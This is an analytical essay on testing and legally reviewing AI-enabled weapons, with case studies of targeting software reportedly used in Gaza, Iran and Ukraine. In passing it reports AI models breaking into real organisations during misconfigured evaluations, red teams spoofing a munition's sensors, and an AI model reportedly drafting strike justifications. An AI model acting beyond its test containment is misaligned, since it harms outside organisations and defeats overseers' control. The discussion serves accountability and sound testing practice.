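Giving officers target lists with planted errors would show how well people catch a machine's mistakes. An armed force also needs to know how often the machine makes mistakes, and in what conditions. Engineers call this work test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether a system built to that specification is fit for its intended use. For example, a munition that attacks fishing boats may meet a specification that doesn't mention them, but it would be unfit for use near a harbour.

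The demand that weapons be tested before use can mean very little, because an official can meet it and field a weapon despite a bad test report. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. The decision to field a system also weighs military need, cost and schedule, and someone outside the test organisation usually makes it.

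### From specification to service

Suppose a navy wants a successor to the Harpy that uses machine learning to recognise radars, and plans to use it over a coast with fishing villages. The navy's staff first write a specification that defines success: which radar models the munition must find, how long it may search, in what weather, and how many wrong attacks the navy will tolerate. Setting that last figure is an upper-level decision, because whoever sets it accepts in advance that some attacks will hit the wrong object.

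Simulation shows whether the software behaves as intended in situations its designers thought of. Engineers can replay recorded signals many thousands of times, add noise and combine rare events that a flight trial might never produce. But the results don't show how the software would respond to anything left out of the simulation, such as a type of boat that nobody modelled.

Field trials show whether the results hold with real sensors, real weather and stray signals. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends operational tests only for AI models that have already looked reliable in developmental tests, with a gradual transition between the two. The advice concerns large AI models, but the order makes sense for a munition too, because a fault that may take engineers an afternoon to deal with in simulation could sink a boat if it first appeared in flight.

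Ordinary trials reveal little about how the munition performs against an enemy who tries to fool it. To test this, the navy needs a red team, a group that plays the enemy and might transmit a copy of a hostile radar's signal from a barge or change the way a real radar transmits. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats such exercises as one part of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and recommends that they cover failures that appear only in sustained use.

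A weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I determines whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. To judge whether an operator can aim a munition at radars, the lawyers need engineers to tell them what else it attacks. They might clear it for the open sea and forbid it near harbours. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, examines who must conduct a review, what it must cover, when it must take place, and whether the duty also binds states outside the Protocol as customary law. The timing matters a great deal for software, because it may change several times after a state has bought the weapon.

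Operator training can show whether the people who launch the munition can predict what it will do. Instructors could show each operator a stretch of coast and its signals, ask what the munition would attack, and compare the answer with a simulation. An operator who gets this wrong isn't ready, even if the weapon did well in its trials.

Once the munition is in service, monitoring shows whether it still behaves as it did in testing. This is difficult for a weapon with no link to its operator. If it dives at a fishing boat ten kilometres offshore, the navy may record only that it found a match and attacked. Someone has to find out what the munition hit before the attack can be counted as a failure.

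### What a test can score

Operational performance is the easiest requirement to measure. Testers know how many radars they placed on the range, so they can count how many the munition found and hit, and measure how long it took.

Testers can also measure distinction, but only for defined targets and settings. If the target is a known radar model among known boats, they know which attacks are wrong and can count them. Distinction is much harder to measure with people, because whether someone is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender depends on intentions and on signals that vary from place to place. Nobody can assemble a representative sample of the ways a soldier might surrender.

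Operational performance and distinction can also conflict. Engineers can set the munition to attack only when the match is nearly perfect, which protects boats but lets more radars escape. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will choose such cautious settings. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether they have. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics of autonomous weapons treat reliability as a simple measure. Supporters make the same mistake when they quote a single high percentage.

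Proportionality judgements have no agreed answers to test against. Testers can check some of the inputs, such as a program's estimate of how many people are in a building or how far the blast will reach, but not whether four civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying one radar. They could ask ten officers, but if six approved the attack and four refused, a program that approved it would match the majority and could still be wrong.

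*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies from 2013 to 2023 and concluded that there was no practical method for imitating the qualitative judgements that proportionality requires. Language models have improved greatly since then and can write a plausible assessment of almost any attack, but testers still have no set of correct answers to check those assessments against.

Ethical acceptability raises the same problem, even where the law is fairly clear. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre's time as a soldier in Afghanistan. A girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not treat her as a target, although the law might have allowed a machine to attack her. Testers who recreated this scene and scored it by the law alone might mark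 the soldiers' decision as a missed target.

Devitt, who now publishes as Conroy, still thinks tests could do much more for civilians. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, recommends scenarios and measures that include factors relevant to humanitarian law, and considers better weapons reviews the easiest improvement. But a test of whether a weapon follows its instructions can't detect bad instructions, and she warns that focusing on predictability is unlikely to prevent the worst outcomes. In her view, some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current conflicts came from people who planned it carefully, using AI that did what they asked.

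### Three thousand clean trials

Even for things that testers can score, showing that a failure is rare takes a surprising number of trials. Suppose the munition has the same probability *p* of attacking a wrong object in every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

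(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 clean trials, the testers can claim only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%. After 300, they can claim it is probably below about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 clean trials, which would take nearly three years at three a day. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the testers can't establish that from these trials.

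A single failure raises the number considerably.

| Wrong attacks during the trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

A rule that demands 3,000 trials without a failure would also reject some very good weapons. A munition that fails once in 10,000 trials on average is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. A munition that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 5% chance of passing. If a manufacturer submits twenty versions of that quality, one will pass on average, and the manufacturer can truthfully report that it completed 3,000 trials without a failure.

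The number of trials needed depends on the standard the weapon has to meet. If human operators attacked the wrong object 2% of the time (an invented figure), someone who only wanted the machine to do no worse could settle for about 150 trials without an error. Someone who wanted an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000.

Whoever sets the standard also has to decide whether a trial is one signal or one flight. Suppose the munition meets 50 signals from harmless sources on each flight and wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of them. If it flies on after each harmless signal, about 5 in 100 flights will end in a wrong attack. A commander who sees only the error rate per signal could underestimate the risk of each flight.

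### New places, new tricks and new software

The calculation applies when the trials resemble the intended use. Suppose that 1 in 100 harmless signals on the test range comes from a fishing boat, and that the munition mistakes 1 boat in 10 for a radar but makes no other errors. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Along a coast where 30 in 100 harmless signals come from fishing boats, the same munition with the same software fails 3 times in 100, which is 30 times the rate found in testing.

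Testers can look for this by examining different conditions separately, but the number of trials needed grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two kinds of enemy jamming make 24 combinations. If the navy divides 3,000 clean trials equally among them, each combination gets 125, and the upper bound for each is about 2.4%. Showing 1 in 1,000 for each would take about 72,000 trials. Simulation can provide that many, but its results are only as reliable as the evidence that it matches the real coast.

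This is why narrow tasks are much easier to certify. Conroy gives the example of a close-in gun such as the Phalanx, which can be highly reliable within a small range of lawful behaviour. Such a gun meets fewer kinds of harmless object than a munition that spends hours over a coast.

The formula also assumes that failures turn up by chance, but an enemy looks for them on purpose. A signal that makes the munition attack a hospital roof may never occur in 3,000 ordinary trials, but an enemy who discovers it can transmit it every day. Red teaming helps because a friendly team searches for these failures first. It doesn't produce a comparable failure rate, since a red team that finds nothing may have run out of ideas.

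Devitt's discussion of deception suggests a useful kind of trial. In her example, an enemy has secretly taken over the data feed to a tank, and the false feed shows civilians in front of a building that the crew is about to attack. By coincidence, civilians really are there. The crew is right to hold its fire, but only by luck, because it would have believed civilians were there even if the street had been empty. An ordinary test would count this as a success. Testers could catch the problem by running the scene twice with the same false feed, once with civilians and once without, and checking whether the system's answer changes. They could test the munition in the same way by switching off the real radar while leaving the decoy running.

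Once an armed force discovers that the enemy can deceive its weapon, it will want to change the software quickly, but a rushed change gives soldiers a weapon that nobody has fully checked. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes how lawyers and engineers at a symposium in May 2025 discussed this conflict between rapid modifications and the duty to review them. The American directive requires a new review when algorithms change substantially, but somebody still has to judge how much of the old evidence applies to the new version.

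Some test results may still apply after a software update. If the update only changes how the munition reports its battery level, and engineers can show that this code doesn't affect target recognition, they have little reason to repeat 3,000 trials. If they have retrained the recognition software, they can't assume it still handles the old cases correctly. They can check by replaying old recordings overnight, but after many updates they may have tuned the software to those recordings rather than to conditions on the coast.

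In every such case, the weak point is the reasoning that connects a test to real use. This reasoning is part of what Richard and colleagues call an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, including that a system behaves repeatably and that old evidence stays valid. AI agents of the kind Davidovic discusses weaken all eight. An armed force might therefore run every required test and file every report without good grounds to believe the system will behave the same way in service.

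This matters most for upper-level targeting, because armed forces want to use such agents in headquarters. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing in its announcement. An agent's errors can build up over a chain of steps, so testing each step separately would make the agent look much more reliable than it is. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, and no later step corrects an earlier mistake, the whole chain is right only about 82% of the time.

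Richard and colleagues think that armed forces can still use testing to support narrower claims about such systems, provided that the methods mature. For example, they could show that an agent stays within a defined mission, obeys limits that other software enforces while it runs, and varies by a known amount from one run to the next. Testers could examine the claim that "this agent ranks radars from these three sources", but not the broader claim that "this agent supports targeting".

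### Weapons that keep learning

Most machine-learning weapons would learn before they enter service and then stay fixed until someone updates them. A weapon that learns in use is harder to test, because the version that attacks may differ from the version that passed. For example, it could complete 3,000 trials without error and change what it classifies as a radar the next day.

Lundgren and Wood doubt that anyone could test such a weapon properly, but McFarland and Assaad are more cautious in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023). They agree that learning after deployment greatly complicates a weapons review. As Wood reads them, they argue that it makes the necessary review far stricter, not that it automatically makes a weapon unpredictable or unlawful. One popular proposal is to repeat the review in the field as the weapon changes, which they consider lawful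 only within limits that depend on how much legal risk the learning creates.

The disagreement is smaller if one distinguishes between the things a weapon may learn. Learning to save fuel in a headwind could make a munition safer for a fishing boat, or at least no more dangerous, but learning new radar signals could cause it to misidentify the boat's navigation radar as one of them. An armed force could allow fuel-saving changes without a new review and withhold any change that affects target recognition until engineers have tested it. This works only if the software keeps the two separate, since a munition that flies lower to save fuel may also scan the coast from an angle that nobody tested.

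Fixed software doesn't remove the problem either. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory is a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. A targeting agent might store a note that radars are hidden in a certain village, and that note could affect every later recommendation about the village. A ban on learning during use would therefore need to cover stored notes as well as changes to the model.

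### Whether anyone has to understand the weapon

A weapon could pass every test without anyone knowing how it recognises a target. Large machine-learning systems are usually opaque, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other. Researchers in "explainable AI" are trying to make the reasons for such systems' outputs understandable. The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as relevant to the development and use of autonomous weapons.

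Wood thinks they overrate it. Many existing autonomous weapons contain no AI at all, and users only need to know when the weapons work and when they don't. An operator who can't repair a missile can still know not to fire it near a friendly radar. Some opaque systems are also used for tasks where they are unlikely to hit the wrong target, such as fighting other aircraft at close range.

His argument is strongest for weapons that nobody supervises. If a munition has no link to its operator, no one can read the explanations it produces in flight, however good they are. Explanations produced before launch aren't useful either, because the munition's decisions will depend on angles, temperatures and objects it hasn't yet detected. Any list of possible factors short enough to use would leave out some that matter.

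For supervised weapons, Wood worries that explanations will mislead. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, software marked the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and then those that counted as evidence for "transverse flute". The two sets of marks looked almost the same. A soldier who saw only one set might have found it convincing. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explanations as a substitute for training on the particular weapon and move people between systems too freely.

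He concludes that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes. Users need to know the machine well, much as a soldier who works with an animal can learn to predict its behaviour without knowing what it is thinking.

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) takes the opposite view, that transparency and explainability are crucial for the algorithms in autonomous weapons because military personnel need to understand why a machine acts as it does to trust it and hold people accountable. The article also grants that such complex systems are difficult to test thoroughly. This makes the demand for explanations more attractive, because knowing why the software succeeded in the situations tested would help to predict how it will perform in others.

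There is little evidence about whether explanations help users. A report from FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, found that current explanation techniques are useful mainly for finding bugs during development, and that more research is needed to show whether they help users form an accurate idea of a system. Most research on explanations can't answer this question because it doesn't test them on people, as the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) indicates.

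Even on Wood's view, though, explanations matter to the second supposed agreement, on testing before use, because testers belong on the engineers' side of his division. Suppose two munitions each complete 3,000 trials without an error. One has learned the shape of a hostile radar's signal. The other has learned to detect a faint hum from the equipment that the engineers used to record every hostile radar. The same equipment supplied the signals for the trials, so both munitions get identical results, but only the first will work over the coast. An explanation might reveal the difference, but more trials of the same kind would not.

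Wood's alternative also has a weakness, because soldiers can become familiar with a machine only if it stays the same for long enough. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, acknowledge that engineers may retrain systems within months or weeks, before anyone can fully review the previous version. An operator's familiarity with the weapon would then become outdated, as would its test results.

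Wood and Rebera rely instead on the character and practical judgement of the people who use opaque systems, and want armed forces to train both. They argue that a targeting system might correctly identify lawful targets and still miss reasons not to attack them, as in the case of the girl with the goats. This is a good reason to train officers well, but it means proving that the officer, rather than the machine, can be trusted. Wood and Rebera say that many of the qualities they value can't be quantified, so no test could certify that an officer has enough of them.

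Wood's case is also weaker for software that proposes targets, because an explanation can point a reviewer to evidence she has time to check. In an example from Wood and Rebera, a program flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewer looks at the video and sees no weapon.

### Who tests, who sees the results and what a failure changes

The manufacturer knows the system best and has the strongest reason to want it to pass its tests. The armed force that ordered it knows the intended use but may be in a hurry. An independent office has less at stake, though it depends on the others for access and data. People could agree that testing should precede use and still disagree about which of these they trust to do the testing.

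Opponents and supporters may also disagree about who has to prove what. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) argues that those who oppose a general ban must show that the weapons comply with the law of armed conflict, through extensive tests of specific models in realistic combat situations. If a government accepts this, missing data count against the weapon, whereas they count in its favor if critics have to prove that it is unlawful. The choice matters more where trials are expensive or secret, because data will often be missing.

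*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) worked through a scenario in which the Pentagon buys AI for targeting. It found that American policy addresses how such software behaves across different conditions, but much of the AI-specific content is in supplementary guidance rather than in the core software-testing rules that managers must follow. A manager who followed only the core rules could miss the questions that matter most for a system whose behaviour varies.

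Outsiders can seldom check test results. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that armed forces may classify much of a system's design and development. The reliability of commercial products can also be unclear. The paper mentions Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that has offered its services to Ukraine and claims to hold 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. The number of images doesn't measure how often the software confuses two faces.

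The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a well-known public test, have the opposite limitation. As Wood describes, AI pilots reliably beat humans in several respects, but the contest was close combat between fighter aircraft. Winning it is evidence of operational performance but almost no evidence of distinction, because the AI pilots did not have to tell enemy fighters from airliners.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported serious failures in their own evaluation programmes. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Richard and colleagues stress that the incidents concerned cyber capabilities, and the incidents don't establish a failure rate for any weapon. But they do show that a test can cause harm if it isn't properly contained. A navy would have the same worry about a munition flying beyond the test range.

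Governments are unlikely to disclose weapons tests in full, for the serious reason that an enemy could exploit a list of signals that fool the munition. But a government could publish the number of trials, the kinds of terrain, the definition of failure and who did the testing without revealing those signals. *Through a Glass, Darkly* goes further and says that outsiders should ideally evaluate or audit military AI. An auditor with a security clearance could check the secret results, although a foreign government might not trust an auditor chosen by the weapon's owner.

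The hardest disagreement may be over what to do after a bad test result. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether commanders may use an AI system at all if a reviewer finds after testing that it can't be completely trusted. Requiring complete trust would probably rule out every weapon. Cools and Maathuis conclude that nobody can fully assure the reliability of an autonomous weapon, because its parts interact unpredictably and it will meet unexpected situations. Much the same is true of a crewed aircraft. But if reviewers accept degrees of trust, they need to say which uses each degree allows. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context and limits than on the system itself.

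Suppose the new munition attacks two fishing boats in 500 trials. The navy could clear it for deserts only, which is consistent with the result if commanders keep to the limit. It could correct the software and test again, which is reasonable if the new trials use new boats and the navy also reports the original failure. Or it could decide that the radars are important enough to accept two attacks on boats in 500 trials. Richard and colleagues propose giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty, so that a temporary approval doesn't become permanent by default. An opponent of autonomous weapons would still want to know, before the first trial, how many attacks on boats would lead the navy to abandon the munition.

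## How targeting systems are used in current wars

Armed forces fighting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine have already had to decide how much testing and human checking is enough. Much of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from anonymous sources. A claim counts here as officially confirmed if the armed force concerned has acknowledged it, though it may still be false. Some claims come from named witnesses, who have direct experience and have spoken publicly. All other claims count as alleged, including the detailed accounts of anonymous officers, some of which are well supported.

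### Software that nominates people and buildings in Gaza

Israel's military, the IDF, has confirmed that its analysts use two tools, Habsora (also called the Gospel) and Lavender. Habsora combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that may have a military use, according to the IDF (2024). Lavender organises information about suspected members of armed groups. Both are used in target development, the second phase of the targeting cycle. A third system, Fire Factory, has helped to plan air strikes since 2021, according to IEMed (2025), a research institute on the Mediterranean.

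Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. In November 2023, the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. It now insists that neither tool generates targets by itself, but Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

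The accounts conflict most over Lavender. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that the military uses no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

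The tool in the lecture starts with people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. It learns which features they share, then scores everyone else by how closely their records match. Officers reportedly set the score above which somebody can become a target. Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, gives examples of such features in a book, including being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. These are much weaker clues in wartime, when civilians flee their homes and lose, lend or replace their phones.

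The official account of what happens to a nomination differs sharply from what anonymous sources told the Washington Post and +972 Magazine for their investigations. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six intelligence officers.

| Step | The Israeli military's account | Anonymous sources' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | An analyst identifies every target, and an entry in Lavender is never enough by itself | Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people |
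| Checking | The analyst examines the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the result | For alleged junior militants, officers often checked only that the target was a man |
| Time per target | No figure | About 20 seconds in one officer's account to +972, and from three minutes to five hours in the Post's |
| Civilian harm | Commanders weigh it against the military advantage of each strike | For some weeks a fixed limit applied, up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant |
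| Testing | No results | A manual check of several hundred names found 90% of them correct |

The two investigations are more consistent than the checking times they report suggest. According to the Post's sources, analysts originally needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. The military reduced this to one at the start of the war, and some soldiers attacked people without any. Checks could therefore have taken anywhere from seconds to five hours, depending on when they were done or whether the target was a senior commander or an alleged foot soldier.

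Staff shortages only partly explain such short checks. The Post's sources describe about 300 soldiers working around the clock in the target centre. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about eight 8-hour shifts per soldier, while spending 20 seconds on each would have taken about 40 minutes per soldier. These figures are rough, since some of the soldiers had other work and there were also buildings to check. One officer who defended the practice told +972 Magazine that junior militants were not worth the time.

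### What the 90% figure means

According to the officers, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked the sample. If so, the army tested the system before relying on it this heavily, then accepted a list on which it expected one name in ten to be wrong. That would be about 3,700 people if the rate held for all 37,000. The number of them the army attacked is unknown.

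The figure is the share of names on the list that are correct, which is the right thing to measure, unlike the 95% in the invented screening of a million people. If the staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the true share was probably between about 86% and 93%, so the sample size is not the main problem either.

A more serious problem is how the staff defined a correct result. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data treated some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If those who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked a civil defence worker as a correct result. The legal test is whether someone belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities, and a connection with Hamas doesn't prove either.

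The list also changed after the check. A senior officer said that on days with too few targets, his unit lowered the score threshold for an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of the 10,000 people on a list are fighters, and a lower threshold adds 5,000 people of whom only 60% are. The share of fighters on the whole list falls to 80% with the same software, so a test result for one threshold doesn't apply to a lower one.

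*Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the military's stated goal for Habsora is a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and a human analyst's. A match is good evidence that the software works if the analyst worked without seeing its recommendation, but an analyst who saw it first may just have accepted it.

The Post's sources also describe internal audits. One found that some Arabic-processing programs misinterpreted important slang, and another found a language program less accurate than a human officer. Senior commanders reportedly could not tell from their intelligence reports whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so they could not have used the audits to decide which findings to question.

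Software was allegedly used in later steps too. For the finding step in the fifth phase of the targeting cycle, a tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. Other programs estimated how many civilians were near a target, partly by counting mobile phones. Human Rights Watch found what appear to be operational data for such estimates, which the military had posted online, apparently by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census, so an officer could study such an estimate carefully and still get the number of residents wrong.

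### American targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, confirmed that his forces were using AI. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes him saying that the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. He did not name the systems. In April he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

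Press reports give more detail. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) names the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, as the main system. Maven combined satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classified targets, recommended weapons and assembled strike plans. Anthropic's Claude, the model at the centre of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, reportedly ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If these reports are right, software helped develop targets, choose weapons and plan missions, and people approved the resulting attacks.

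It is not known how long officers took to approve each target. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, but many officers could have approved targets at the same time, and some could have done so weeks earlier. Cooper's "seconds" describe how fast the tools process data, not how long an officer takes to decide. An officer might even use the time saved to look at a target more carefully.

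On the first day, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at more than 150 and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The Pentagon said in March that it was investigating but had not published the results by late October. The claims that follow are therefore allegations, mainly from officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg.

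The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Seven years later, Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also cites Bloomberg.

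Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements may be true, because a program can pass every test in its specification while its users rely on it for something the specification doesn't cover. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine intelligence for reasons to reject a target, according to a source in the same report.

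The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Former officers interviewed by Semafor blamed the people who had failed to update the record, rather than AI. But it also matters that other staff failed to look for a mistake, and they may have been less careful because they trusted Maven. The available reports don't establish how much difference that trust made.

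If Claude did draft legal justifications, another risk is that an officer may treat them as a second opinion on whether a site is a lawful target. A justification written from the same outdated record would repeat the mistake in legal language. Nobody has reported that this happened with the school.

Little is publicly known about tests of these tools. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's own data put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. The consequences of those errors depend on whether the system missed launchers or labelled lorries as launchers. Image recognition may have played no part in the Minab strike. The missiles hit a building whose precise location the military knew, and the mistake was about what the building was.

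### Drones that finish an attack in Ukraine

Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian drone and its operator, usually when the drone is close to its target. Ukrainian firms have responded with "last-mile" autonomy, which lets the drone complete the attack without the link. Wood and colleagues cite two makers, TAF Drones and The Fourth Law. TAF says its module keeps aiming precisely when communication fails or the target moves, but this claim needs independent confirmation.

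The machine acts in the fifth phase, between the operator's choice of target and the explosion. What the operator has approved depends on what the software does after the link fails. Suppose an operator marks a military truck on the video and loses contact with the drone 400 metres from the truck. If the software only follows that truck, the operator has chosen the target and the machine is steering. If the truck disappears behind trees and the drone attacks a different truck that comes out, the machine has chosen the target. If the link fails before the operator has marked anything and the drone then looks for a truck itself, the operator has approved the mission but no particular target.

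Wood and colleagues see such systems mainly as a fail-safe, and think many will often not operate as autonomous weapons. But the GGE's test depends on what a weapon can do, so a drone that can choose another truck could count as autonomous even if it never chooses one.

It is also unclear how long an operator has to consider a target before approving an attack. An operator who has followed a truck for ten minutes has had longer than one who marks it as the picture breaks up. In either case, once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack, and the operator won't see if the soldiers in the truck raise their hands in the last few seconds.

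Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A manufacturer has little reason to invent a weakness in this technology, although his company sells semi-autonomous drones and may benefit if buyers distrust full automation. His remark is a practitioner's estimate and doesn't include the number of attacks or the conditions. It also concerns missed targets, so it doesn't show how often a drone hits the wrong thing.

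Makers sometimes quote the amount of training data instead. Like Clearview AI's count of faces, this number doesn't measure accuracy. Wood and colleagues mention a South Korean anti-tank missile whose recognition software was trained on more than 800,000 images, which would last about nine hours at most if played as a film.

### Whether a person still decides

In Gaza and Iran, software has influenced the upper-level targeting decisions that opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons supposedly agree humans should make. In Ukraine, the kind of autonomy that dominates treaty talks appears in a narrow form, during the last moments of an attack on a target that a person has usually chosen. This looks like the reverse of that supposed agreement.

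This pattern probably depends more on what slows each armed force down than on any view about which tasks machines should do. In Ukraine, jamming stops attacks that a person has already approved, so software replaces the radio link. Israel and the United States could already strike quickly, but needed more targets than their analysts could find. In his book, Sariel complains of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He still leaves the decision to attack to people, but his complaint suggests that at least one influential supporter of military AI sees human work at the upper level as a delay to be reduced.

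There is a serious case that the agreement still holds. Both militaries say that people make the final decisions, and Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran. Even the most damaging accounts from Gaza describe people, not Lavender, making important choices. According to +972's sources, officers decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank, accepted a known error rate, changed the threshold and set the number of civilians they could kill. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had slowed.

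On this reading, people kept control of target categories and rules, and civilians died because of how they used that control. If so, human control does not protect civilians by itself. This reading also supports Conroy's warning that predictable weapons can do terrible harm when people give them bad instructions.

But controlling the rules is different from deciding about a particular person. An officer who listens to a recording for 20 seconds to confirm that the speaker is a man hasn't judged whether he is a fighter. The officer is relying on the software's classification, and if it misidentified the man as someone who used to own his phone, the check can't reveal the error. The senior officer who described this check to +972 said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

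Additional approvals don't necessarily prevent mistakes. Suppose an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each overlook a wrong target 20% of the time (an invented figure). If they examine the evidence independently, all three will overlook it in fewer than 1% of cases. If the officer and the commander rely on the analyst, the chance is still 20%. The Israeli military describes a procedure that includes these three people, but the protection it provides depends on how much of the evidence each of them examines afresh. In Minab, a long chain of people may have relied on one old database entry.

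If the anonymous officers are right, Israel delegated to software the decision about who was a fighter for many alleged junior militants in the first weeks of the war. The same accounts suggest that officers took more care over senior commanders. There is too little public evidence to tell whether the United States delegated this decision in its campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports concern that people with less time to review targets will rely too much on the software, but it does not follow from this concern that they did.

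The number of Lavender's suggestions that analysts rejected would help to settle whether they were exercising judgement. They were if they rejected one in five after reading the intelligence, but not if the only people they rejected were women. The Israeli military's statements don't include this number, although it would reveal little of use to an enemy.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts that the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons, because a human decides separately whether to attack. But it argues that they raise similar problems, since users can't check how the software reached its result and may trust it too much. A treaty limited to weapons that select and engage targets would not cover Lavender, even though Lavender may have influenced far more deaths than any autonomous weapon in use.

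Wood and colleagues also find nomination software, which recommends targets, more troubling than last-mile systems in one respect, because it can let people pass on the moral burden of deciding who might die. They think last-mile systems mainly raise questions of reliability. Their comparison fits a drone that follows a marked truck, but it fits less well if the drone may choose another truck, because the operator has then passed on part of that burden.

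### Secrecy, interests and missing comparisons

Secrecy limits all this evidence. The Post notes that describing Israeli military technology without permission is a crime, so its sources stayed anonymous. Readers can't tell whether any of them also spoke to +972, so the two investigations' reports of the same check on a target's sex may not be independent. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests the tools are meant to increase speed rather than accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the tools.

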